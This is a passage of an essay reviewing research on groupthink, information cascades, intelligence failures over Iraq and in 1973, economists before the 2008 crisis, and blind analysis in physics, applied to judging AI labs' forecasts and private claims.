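Groups may search harder if they think there is an answer to find. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups tried to identify the guilty suspect in a criminal case, with the critical clues split among their members. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, 67% succeeded, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient and they would have to make a judgment. Forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability probably feels more like making a judgment from insufficient evidence.

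These experiments weaken one reason for deferring to a lab, which is that its staff may together hold evidence that outsiders lack. Their shared opinion may reflect only the evidence that all of them already knew. An engineer with an odd result that counts against the consensus is in the same position as the student who had read two good things about candidate A.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Information cascades can form without any discussion. Anderson and Holt produced them in a laboratory in 1997. Participants earned money for correctly guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Each privately drew a ball, which pointed to the right urn two times in three, and then announced a guess that everyone after them could hear. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses leaned far enough one way that a cascade was the rational response, and one formed in 41 of them.

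Later work suggests that people copy less than they should. In 2010, Weizsäcker combined data from 13 such experiments and found that participants usually stuck with their own evidence even when following the others would have paid better. On average, they abandoned it only when the odds that it was misleading exceeded two to one. Someone who hears two matching guesses and then draws a ball that contradicts them faces odds of almost exactly two to one, which may be why cascades in the urn game were common but not universal.

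This stubbornness is good for the group because a person who goes against the earlier guesses gives everyone else new evidence. Real cascades should therefore be easier to break than the ones in the model. But people might not be as stubborn when the earlier guesses come from colleagues they admire.

### Seeing other people's estimates

The results of two well-known experiments on numerical estimates seem to conflict on whether people should see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 participants factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland. They answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the average of their group's estimates, some saw every estimate and some saw nothing.

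When participants saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but their collective error didn't improve. As the range of answers shrank, the truth tended to end up near its edge, so the range would have misled anyone who took it as a margin of error.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence can make a group's average answer more accurate. They randomly assigned 1,360 people recruited online to three conditions. In the decentralised networks, each of 40 people saw the average answer of four neighbours. In the centralised networks, one person was connected to everyone else. People in the control group saw nobody else's answers. Averages became more accurate in the decentralised networks, while in the centralised ones accuracy depended on the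 person in the middle.

Becker and colleagues found that the group's average improved because the more accurate people tended to revise their answers less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 95, 140 and 155, for an average of 130. Each then sees the average of the other two. If all three move halfway towards it, the group's average stays at 130. If the person who guessed 95 moves only a tenth of the way and the others move halfway, the group's average falls to 123. If instead the person who guessed 155 moves only a tenth of the way, it rises to 135.

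Nobody dominated the groups in the earlier experiment either, so the absence of a dominant person doesn't explain why the results differ. The earlier experiment had far fewer participants, which makes a modest improvement harder to detect, and they saw the whole group's answers, not just those of a few neighbours. The two teams also measured accuracy differently. Lorenz and colleagues used the logarithms of the estimates, so that a few enormous guesses would not outweigh the rest, while Becker and colleagues used the ordinary average, which improves considerably when someone withdraws an enormous guess.

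*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the earlier experiment's results. In the model, social influence can help or harm a crowd's judgment, depending on how varied and how accurate the opinions are at the start. For instance, a crowd whose average opinion is already close to the truth has little to gain.

Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets covering 4,002 people and found that the outcome depends on the combination of network structure and the initial spread of estimates, not on structure alone. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, still treats centralization as the key property of a network for this kind of task.

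People who know the population density of Switzerland probably also know that they know it, so their confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy. It is not known whether the most stubborn forecasters of AI progress are also the most accurate, and a lab would need to score forecasts against outcomes to find out. The lab also cannot learn much from seeing its staff's forecasts converge, since estimates converged in both experiments.

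### From strangers to colleagues

Most of these experiments brought strangers together for about an hour to answer a question that mattered little to them. Random assignment makes the results easier to interpret than anything an outsider could observe at a company. When Stasser and Titus's groups did worse with the facts scattered among their members, recruitment could not have been the reason. In a real lab, the effects of talking are hard to separate from those of hiring.

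But people who know each other may behave differently. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had three-person groups identify the culprit in a criminal case. When everyone had the same clues, groups of strangers did best. When each member had different clues, groups with at least two acquaintances did best, because acquaintances pooled what they knew while strangers just added up their opinions. Colleagues at a lab may therefore be better at sharing odd findings than the student groups were.

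Professional experience by itself seems to help less. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, gave a similar task to 141 experienced board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in 47 groups of three. Each group had to choose a manager and was told that there was an objectively best candidate. Only a fifth of the groups found that candidate, yet the board members were satisfied with how they had decided. However, the researchers had put them into groups at random, so most had probably never worked together.

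American judges do work together for years. *Polarization* reports that in many areas of law, the best predictor of a judge's vote on a three-member panel is who appointed the other two judges. The claim is about votes, though, and a judge who hasn't changed their mind may still go along with two colleagues to avoid writing a dissent.

Studies of established teams also complicate Janis's account. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams*, examined the top teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, each during a period of success and a period of failure. Janis's descriptions fitted the two periods moderately well. But successful teams also showed some of his warning signs, such as cohesion and strong, opinionated leaders, and failing teams sometimes argued until they split into factions.

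An hour-long laboratory experiment also leaves out most of the effects of working at one company for years. Participants' salaries and friendships don't depend on their estimates of Switzerland's population density, so the experiments probably understate the pressure to agree. They also leave out the experience of being wrong as a group and having to explain why. Colleagues who forecast what next year's model will do get that experience fairly often, but those who judge whether a model is safe may wait much longer for it.

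## Inquiries into failures of intelligence agencies and financial institutions

After a serious enough mistake, investigators sometimes get to read an expert group's files and trace how established colleagues formed a belief over months or years. The best-documented cases come from intelligence agencies and from institutions that failed to foresee the 2008 financial crisis. Intelligence agencies, like AI labs, keep much of their evidence secret.

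### The aluminium tubes

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, searchers found no biological weapons, no substantial stock of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme since 1991. Two American inquiries traced how the agencies had made this error. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its findings in *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, published its account of Iraq in *Case Study* (2005).

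The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of them, made of a very strong alloy. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed inside a thin-walled tube, so Iraq might have wanted the tubes for a bomb programme. It might also have wanted them as casings for small rockets.

On 10 April 2001 the CIA told senior officials that the tubes Iraq was trying to buy had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". It did not explain why, and the judgment came largely from one analyst, a centrifuge specialist. A day later analysts at the Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, agreed that Iraq could make centrifuge parts from the tubes but thought they were more likely meant for rockets. The tubes were only half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested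 in 1990, and the buyers were haggling over the price with several suppliers, which seemed more like an ordinary military purchase. The analysts had not yet found a rocket that the tubes would fit.

Within a month the department's analysts had found that Iraq had for years made 81-millimetre rockets from such tubes. In 1996 Iraq had declared tubes of the same alloy and dimensions to international inspectors, who found more than 66,000 of them at one industrial complex. In August 2001 the department argued in an eight-page analysis that the new tubes were also meant for rockets. It noted that their walls were more than three times as thick as those in known aluminium centrifuges.

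In July 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes matched a published centrifuge design from the 1950s, but the Senate committee found that they were more than twice as long as the tubes in that design, with walls more than three times as thick. Over the following year the CIA issued at least nine more reports on the tubes without adding any support for its conclusion. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. The CIA first published its reasoning in detail in August 2002, sixteen months after announcing its conclusion. Its director, who also oversaw the other agencies, told the committee that he had not known about the dispute until that September.

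The agencies then wrote the joint estimate in a few weeks at senators' request. It described Iraq's pursuit of the tubes as "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. Four agencies supported that reading, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

The number of analysts who agreed with the CIA would have been misleading, because the supporters had relied on one another. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had found the CIA's presentation "very compelling" and repeated an incorrect measurement from it. The CIA became more confident because the army's specialists in conventional weapons also thought the tubes were wrong for rockets, but those specialists did not know the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. One of them had read nothing by the Energy Department and knew its position only from the two agencies that disagreed with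 it. In September 2002 the CIA gave a team of contractors a stack of its own documents, and they endorsed its view the next day without consulting the Energy Department.

A CIA officer suggested an easy check, which was to obtain the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, saying it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. One of its analysts told the committee, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

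By then, analysts were treating even evidence against the theory as support for it. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found everything they saw consistent with rockets, the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence of any other use. The commission concluded that analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove.

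Investigators searching Iraq after the war also learned why it had demanded such precise tubes, a demand the CIA had taken as a sign of nuclear use. Iraqi engineers were under pressure to fix inaccurate rockets quickly, and they tightened the specifications partly in the hope of improving accuracy and partly to look effective.

The Energy Department resisted the majority on the question it knew most about, but wrongly agreed with it on the larger question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. There it relied on other evidence that the commission considered very thin, including a report of a uranium deal with Niger that turned out to come from forged documents. One of the department's analysts said there had been no political pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

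### Groupthink or an untested inference

The Senate committee blamed groupthink. It found that analysts treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive and assumed that informants who denied that weapons existed were lying or ignorant. The agencies already had procedures for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocates and red teams, but did not use them because nobody saw a need.

The committee also described an error it called "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. For example, the estimate stated that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have up to 500 tonnes of them. This conclusion relied largely on a judgment that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons around in spring 2002, which relied largely on the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck. If three such steps each had a 70% chance of being right, given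 that the previous one was, the chance that all three were right would be only 34%. Forecasts of AI progress can have the same structure, as when an estimate of today's speedup supports a date for automated research, which supports a date for a larger development.

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, argues that groupthink is the wrong diagnosis of the intelligence failure on Iraq. Janis was describing small, close-knit groups, whereas the work on Iraq was done by individuals in relative isolation and by large groups with changing membership. Analysts also argued fiercely about the aluminum tubes. Jervis accepts that the Senate committee was using the word loosely, to mean general pressure to conform. But when several intelligent people believe something, others have a fair reason to take it seriously, and Jervis suspects that successful analysis involves just as much agreement.

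Jervis thinks the analysts believed Iraq had the weapons mainly because it was plausible. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and was obstructing inspectors at the risk of being overthrown. Foreign intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, reached the same general conclusion. Saddam had in fact given up the weapons but wanted Iran and his own people to think he might still have them, which was harder to believe. Jervis thinks even flawless analysts should have judged that Iraq probably had active weapons programmes, though with much less certainty.

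Analysts failed to test this inference. They thought it suspicious that Iraq bought the tubes through intermediaries, but Iraq also used front companies to import legitimate goods, and sanctions barred it from buying such tubes even for rockets. Iraq would have hidden the purchase whether the tubes were for rockets or centrifuges, so the secrecy should not have changed anyone's estimate. Jervis also faults analysts for not asking what else they should have seen if the programme were real. A country building centrifuges needs many other parts, and there was little sign that Iraq was looking for them. The analysts also gave little weight to the fact that a big search for informants had turned up very little.

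Jervis's argument is a better excuse for the general suspicion of Iraq than for the error about the tubes. The commission thought the tubes were a largely technical question and that the critical facts were known or knowable. *Technical Difficulties*, an article published by Brookings, puts much of the blame on technical incompetence, including numerical mistakes. But incompetence does not explain why the mistakes lasted so long after the Energy Department had published better figures. Jervis mentions several things that helped preserve them, including an old feud between the two agencies' centrifuge experts and a committee for settling technical disputes that never ruled on the tubes.

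Jervis also suspects that if a different analyst had held the centrifuge post, the CIA would probably have taken a less definite position. A single early judgment had an outsized effect, as in an information cascade. But anyone with access could have read the Energy Department's contrary evidence, so this was not a pure cascade.

Many people blame political pressure instead. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) found that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate suggested undue influence but did not prove it. ISIS (2003), an account from the time by the Institute for Science and International Security, reported that officials first presented the nuclear claim as undisputed, and that several analysts felt under pressure not to speak publicly. The Senate committee and the commission found no evidence that pressure had changed analysts' judgments,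 but the commission did find, as the Arms Control Association noted, that the working environment discouraged scepticism.

The dates support the commission's account of how the belief began. The CIA reached its view of the tubes in April 2001, before the attacks of 11 September and well before the campaign for war. The agencies also resisted strong pressure to say that Iraq was working closely with al-Qaeda. Political incentives may have mattered more later, by helping to sustain a belief they had not created. When the returning inspectors found no weapons, the agencies did not reconsider, and Jervis suspects that by then analysts knew the war was coming and had stopped examining the evidence carefully.

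### Israel in 1973 and the duty to argue the other side

Israel had made a similar mistake thirty years earlier. Its military intelligence service believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this theory "the Conception". Because of it, analysts explained away the military build-up on both borders as exercises or defensive measures. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973.

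The official inquiry, chaired by Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, concluded that the intelligence chiefs had received plenty of warning but had clung to the Conception. The theory had been reasonable at first, since it reflected good secret information about Egypt's earlier plans, but the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, then changed his mind. Jervis writes that Sadat thought a limited fight, rather than a large military victory, would be enough to show that things could not go on as they were and to bring in the United States as a broker. Analysts in both 1973 and 2002 failed to notice that something they had correctly learned about an adversary was no longer true.

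The Agranat commission wanted the government to hear from more than one source of analysis. Military intelligence also set up a small contrarian unit, often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the service's research division, writes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that the unit's staff criticise the service's assessments and write papers arguing for other conclusions, which they can send directly to senior decision-makers. This direct access removes one obstacle that the Energy Department faced in 2001, when the CIA controlled much of what reached the president.

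After the failures over Iraq and 11 September, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the US Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis "as appropriate". A standing duty makes more sense than an optional procedure, because people are least likely to ask for their conclusions to be challenged when they all feel sure. But "as appropriate" leaves the agencies a good deal of discretion.

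There is little evidence on whether either reform made intelligence more accurate. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), by Artner, Girven and Bruce of the RAND Corporation, found that American agencies had not systematically evaluated structured analytic techniques, which include devil's advocacy and red teams. In its small pilot study, intelligence reports that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes than other reports did. Those reports were more thorough in that respect, but their predictions may or may not have been better.

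Israel still had its contrarian unit when Hamas took the country by surprise in October 2023. This failure shows that a country with such a unit can still be taken by surprise, but not that the unit is useless, because nobody can count the surprises it may have prevented. Controlled trials of devil's advocacy offer better evidence than the history of either country.

### Claims that rest on secret evidence

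Secrecy made the error over Iraq harder to correct. While the agencies were drafting the estimate, their most senior officials received reports from a highly placed Iraqi source that were too sensitive to show ordinary analysts. Jervis writes that these reports made the officials more confident, and that the analysts probably sensed it. A military intelligence official later described hearing the vice president speak with certainty about Iraq's weapons and thinking that someone so senior had probably seen more information. The vice president had seen more, but much of it was wrong.

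In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Travers, Van Boven and Judd tested whether people trust information more because it is secret. In one experiment, participants gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, participants judged a document attributed to the State Department or the National Security Council to be of higher quality when it was presented as secret than when it was presented as public. In a third, participants thought better of other people's decisions when those decisions were based on secret information.

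The experiments show that labelling information secret can raise people's opinion of it even when they can judge its content for themselves. Some extra trust can be reasonable, because governments spend heavily to protect some facts, and those facts may on average be more valuable than what they publish. The experiments do not show how much extra trust would be right, and their participants were judging foreign policy, not technology.

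Secrecy also tends to make information less reliable, because fewer people can find mistakes in it. If the CIA had published its comparison with the 1950s centrifuge, any engineer with the original design could have seen that the measurements did not match. Compartments within an organisation have a similar effect. An analyst with doubts may assume that someone with more access has already resolved them, while that person may be relying on the analyst.

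These points matter when weighing a claim that an AI lab bases on an unreleased model or an internal experiment. The lab may well have seen something important, and its staff cannot always describe it. An outsider can still ask whether the claim would be convincing if the same evidence had appeared in an ordinary paper, how many people without a stake in the answer have examined that evidence, and whether anyone who saw it disagreed. A lab usually chooses which private results to mention, so it may have picked a striking result from many less striking ones. The same questions apply to alarming private evidence about safety.

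Colleagues inside a lab also need to ask these questions. An engineer who hears that another team has "seen something" knows only that the team is excited, unless its members say what they saw.

### Economists before the financial crisis

The economists who missed the financial crisis of 2008 had far more public data than the analysts working on Iraq, so lack of evidence is a weaker excuse for them. In 2011 the Independent Evaluation Office of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, a review of the fund's work from 2004 to 2007. The fund's job included warning member countries about such dangers, but as late as April 2007 its main forecast described the risks to the world economy as smaller than six months earlier.

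The evaluators blamed a high degree of groupthink and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. They also found that staff had little incentive to express contrary views, and that some feared doing so would damage their careers. Economists who studied whole economies did not work closely enough with those who studied financial markets. Raghuram Rajan, the fund's chief economist, warned in August 2005 that new financial products might be making the system more dangerous, but the evaluators found that his warning had little influence on the fund's main publications.

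They also found "intellectual capture", in which IMF staff were sometimes in awe of the expertise of authorities such as the US Federal Reserve and tended to adopt their views. An outsider who heard both the IMF and the Federal Reserve describe the American financial system as sound might have taken these as two independent opinions, but the IMF's was closer to a repetition of the Federal Reserve's. Something similar could happen if outside evaluators who admire a lab's researchers rely on them to interpret the results.

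The evaluators named so many causes that it is hard to tell which ones mattered. They also interviewed people after the crash, when staff had reason to remember having doubts and keeping quiet because of pressure.

*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) relies less on memory. It analyses transcripts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee meetings, published about five years later, which record what members said before they knew what would happen. The study found that the committee generally interpreted worrying facts favourably and treated odd ones as minor or normal. Its members discussed falling house prices and trouble in the mortgage market, but failed to see how foreclosures, mortgage-backed securities and the wider economy would affect one another. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee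 left interest rates unchanged.

Fligstein and colleagues attribute this mainly to the members' shared training in macroeconomics, which at the time paid little attention to how the financial system could fail. If this explanation is right, encouraging members to speak up would not have helped much, because few had a contrary view to suppress. The committee would have needed people with different expertise. However, members knew historians would read the transcripts, so they may have voiced their strangest worries elsewhere. The transcripts also cannot show how a similar committee with different training would have done.

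### Liars and believers

Transcripts show what people said, which may differ from what they believed. After the crash, many people suspected that bankers had known all along that the housing market was a bubble and had kept selling mortgage securities for profit. Others thought the bankers had fooled themselves. Outsiders have the same difficulty telling whether an AI lab's staff believe what they say when they claim that transformative AI is close or that their own models are safe.

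In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested whether mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities secretly expected a crash or believed in the market, by looking at what they did with their own homes. Managers who expected a crash would have had good reason, unlike the others, to sell before prices fell, or at least to avoid buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one.

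The study sampled 400 managers from the attendee list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace their property transactions. It compared these with the transactions of two control groups, 400 stock analysts who did not follow housebuilding companies and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

Without the control groups, a finding that the managers bought few homes in 2006 might have meant only that homes had become too expensive for everyone. Stock analysts and lawyers also earned good incomes and faced the same housing market, but they had no special knowledge of mortgages. If the managers had private warning of trouble, their home purchases should therefore have differed from those of the other two groups. Stock analysts were the closer comparison, because they too worked in finance and their pay depended on how well the industry did.

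On average, the managers did not sell their homes before the crash, and they were no more cautious than the control groups from 2004 to 2006. Some groups of managers were especially eager to buy. Their home purchases and sales give no sign that they had a warning, and suggest that most of them believed in what they were selling at work.

The test is limited because people also buy homes to live in, and a family may stay put even when it expects prices to fall, so purchases of second homes are more informative. The sample consisted of middle managers, so it provides little evidence about top executives. Some managers may have expected a fall but thought they would have time to get out.

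Incentives can still matter despite this result, because people can sincerely believe what it suits them to believe, as in Bénabou's model of denial. A sincere lab employee may therefore still be subject to belief drift. Researchers could apply the same design to AI by comparing the savings and property decisions of lab staff with those of similar engineers at other companies. Company shares would complicate the comparison, since they can make employees rich or tie up their money regardless of what they believe.

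### Known failures and hindsight

All of these studies except possibly the home-purchase one began because something had gone wrong, and even that one would have attracted little interest without the crash. They therefore share a weakness of Janis's case histories, which is that failures alone cannot show what caused them. If nine in ten groups that made a disastrous error had ignored dissenters, but eight in ten successful groups had too, knowing that a group ignored dissenters would barely help an outsider predict whether it would make such an error.

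Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Jervis thinks it implausible that the Senate committee would have written the same criticisms if Iraq had turned out to have the weapons. The analysts would have used the same informants and made the same leaps, yet investigators might have praised them for connecting scattered clues. The committee's staff, many of whom were former analysts, did try to set aside what searchers had found until they had finished reviewing the original evidence. The WMD Commission acknowledged that hindsight is a routine risk in such inquiries.

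Hindsight cannot explain everything the inquiries found. The Energy Department wrote its analysis of the tubes in 2001, and the CIA declined to look up the Italian rocket in 2002, so an investigator could call the CIA's decision a mistake without knowing the outcome. Comparisons within a case can also help. The agencies that were wrong about Iraq's weapons were just as secretive and just as dependent on one another when they correctly judged that Iraq had no close working relationship with al-Qaeda.

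Inquiries also seldom examine whether outsiders would have done better. A senior official told the Senate committee that a panel of outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus" for the 2002 estimate. He may have been right, since many foreign intelligence services agreed with it. Most economists outside the IMF also failed to predict the financial crisis. In both cases, the insiders' isolation may have mattered less than an assumption they shared with almost everyone else.

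Official investigators rarely examine a closed group of experts who were right while outsiders doubted them, since no one demands an inquiry into a success. To find out how often closed groups are right, researchers would need to collect the groups' judgments before anyone knew the answers, and then score all of them.

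## Repeated measurements in physics and the practice of blind analysis

Physicists have something close to a record of their own errors and overconfidence in the published measurements of fundamental constants, such as the speed of light and the charge of the electron. Each team publishes a value and an uncertainty, and later teams check both with better equipment.

The stated uncertainty is normally a standard deviation. If a team has judged it correctly, the true value has about a 68% chance of lying within one standard deviation of the result and a 98% chance of lying within 2.3. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) compared old results with newer ones and counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information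 and the Probability of Surprise*, put the share of such results at between about 10% and 40%, when it should have been 2%.

The lower figure is weaker evidence of understated uncertainty than it looks, because new results also have errors. If new measurements were no more precise than old ones, about 10% would miss by that much even if everyone had stated their uncertainty correctly. But new measurements are usually more precise, and this effect could not explain a figure near 40%.

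### The speed of light from 1935 to 1950

In 1935 Pease and Pearson published a measurement of the speed of light that Albert Michelson had begun before his death. The measurement used a rotating mirror and almost 3,000 observations. Over the next six years, physicists using a different method got nearly the same answer. The values below, in kilometres per second, come from Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022). The last column compares each with the modern value of 299,792.458.

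| Year | Source | Value | Stated uncertainty | Error, in stated uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
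| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The worst error in the table is in the recommended value, which the physicist Raymond Birge worked out by reviewing all the earlier measurements. If his uncertainty of 4 had been right, the chance of an error that large would have been less than 1 in 20,000. His uncertainty was smaller than that of any earlier measurement, which makes sense only if the errors in those measurements were independent enough to cancel, but nearly all of them were in the same direction. For about 25 years early in the twentieth century, the one-standard-deviation range around the recommended speed of light did not include the modern value, according to a draft guide from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP 2008).

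Birge returned to the episode in 1957. He counted eight results from six investigators using four methods, and found that they agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated uncertainties implied. Different methods have different faults, so he saw little reason for the results to all be wrong in the same direction by about the same amount.

Part of the problem was that the stated uncertainty of the 1935 result was too small. Birge had set it at 6 after separating the data into good and bad observations. Isaac points out that the spread of all the data would have given 13.3, which puts the modern value only about 1.3 standard deviations from the 1935 result. Birge had also proposed a value of 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, so later experimenters had a number to compare theirs with.

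People who needed the speed of light for practical work helped to correct its accepted value. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding bombers by radar found that the official value gave consistently wrong distances, and that a value about 12 kilometres per second higher removed most of the error. Carl Aslakson, who was surveying with an American radar system, found a similar mismatch with distances measured on the ground. He checked his equipment and calculations, and only as a last resort calculated the speed of light that would make the distances agree. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same mismatch, and her correction implied almost exactly the same speed.

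### Feynman's story about the electron

The best-known story of drift in physics concerns Robert Millikan, who measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops fall. His result was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. According to Richard Feynman, quoted in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), the next published value was a little higher than Millikan's, the one after that a little higher again, and so on until the values settled at the right number. Feynman said that researchers who got a value far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, while those who got one close to his "didn't look so hard".

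SciPython also lists the values its author could find, which only partly fit Feynman's account. In units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, Millikan reported 1.592 ± 0.003 in 1913, and the modern value is 1.6022. An X-ray experiment in 1928 gave 1.5924 ± 0.0023, suspiciously close to Millikan's value. But another in 1929 gave 1.5988 ± 0.0048, and a third in 1931 gave 1.6031 ± 0.0010, slightly above the modern value. The published values thus rose within about three years, not in the long series of small steps that Feynman described. Values published in 1936 ranged from 1.585 to 1.607.

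The list has no measurements between 1917 and 1928, so some of Feynman's small steps could be in papers it omits. It also can't show which results researchers threw away, which is the most important part of the story. But Millikan's figure for viscosity is a simpler explanation for much of the clustering, because anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with that figure would have got a low answer too, however carefully they checked their work.

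The two most overconfident entries in the list are again recommended values based on other people's measurements. Birge's 1929 value, 1.5911 ± 0.0016, was off by nearly seven times its stated uncertainty. DuMond and Cohen's 1951 value, 1.601850 ± 0.000023, was far closer to the modern value but off by about 14 times its stated uncertainty.

### Stopping when the answer looks right

Feynman's explanation may describe physics better than his example does. Birge gave the same explanation for measurements of the speed of light. In his account, a delicate experiment starts with many faults and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for the faults until the result is close to that value, and then stops looking.

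Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, but everyone believes it is 90. A team's apparatus has one fault that adds 15 and another that subtracts 12. The first reading is 103, which looks wrong, so the team searches for a problem, finds the first fault and fixes it. The reading drops to 88, which is close to 90, and the team publishes. Its only correction was valid, but the published result is further from the true value than the first reading was. If the team had kept looking, it would have found the second fault and reported 100.

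*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* attributes the mistake to experimenters who stop looking for errors once their result agrees with earlier ones. It says they should stop when they honestly believe they have dealt with every substantial source of error. In *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, Roodman adds that agreement with earlier results gives no real information about whether an experiment was done correctly.

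This habit should be detectable statistically, because independent measurements should fit the true value better than they fit the average of earlier measurements, which has errors of its own. *Blind Analyses*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, tests this on the history of four particle properties. It uses chi-squared, which divides each measurement's difference from a reference value by its stated uncertainty, squares the results, and adds them up. For about 83 measurements with correctly stated uncertainties, the total should be about 83. It was 131 when each measurement was compared with the average of earlier ones, and 250 when each was compared with the eventual average, which stands in for the true value. The measurements were therefore closer to the earlier averages than to the eventual one, but even around the earlier averages they scattered more than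 their stated uncertainties predict.

Other results agree too well. Roodman found that a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of two particles agreed more closely than would happen by chance all but 1.5% of the time. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements of another quantity, made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well with one another. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

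None of these figures proves that anyone stopped early. Teams that shared a faulty assumption would produce the same pattern, and this may have happened in the oil-drop experiments. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, call the evidence of past bias "at least circumstantial".

The UBC slides describe one case in which the cause is known. An experiment in the 1960s seemed to show that the signal of a particle called the A2 was split into two peaks, and theorists tried to explain why. The experimenters had been discarding whole runs of data in which the split did not appear. Their detector was so complicated that they could always find some fault to justify throwing out a run. The favoured answer here was a surprising discovery, so selective checking can protect a new claim as well as an old one.

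It also needs room for judgment, and analysts often have plenty. *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) describes a project in which 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees show more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link. Estimates across all 29 ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a very strong effect, and the discussion that followed did not settle on a single best method. A team that wanted a particular answer could have reached many of these results through defensible choices.

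### Hiding the answer

Blind analysis removes the temptation by hiding the result from researchers until they have finished working on it. In 1933 the physicist Frank Dunnington used a simple version to measure the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle inside the apparatus, so he asked his machinist to pick one near 340 degrees without telling him the exact value. Dunnington measured the angle only when he was ready to publish.

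KTeV, a particle physics experiment, did the same in software. It was measuring a tiny quantity connected with the difference between matter and antimatter. Its program picked a random number, C, and a random sign, and displayed

hidden result = (+1 or −1) × real result + C

Suppose the real result is 20, C is 37 and the sign is negative, so the screen shows 17. If the team then corrects a fault and the real result rises to 23, the screen shows 14. The team can see that the correction changed the result by 3, but not whether the result rose or fell, or how close it is to the expected value. It therefore can't choose its data, corrections and statistical methods to bring the result closer to that value. The team removed the offset and the sign after it had settled these choices. Roodman reports that it did so only a week before announcing the result.

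A later experiment at Fermilab, which measured the magnetism of a particle called the muon, hid the true result from its analysts in two ways. According to Isaac, an outsider slightly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data, and each of six analysis groups worked with an additional software offset. The groups removed their software offsets once each had finalised its result. Before anyone corrected for the clock change, they compared their results and decided to publish.

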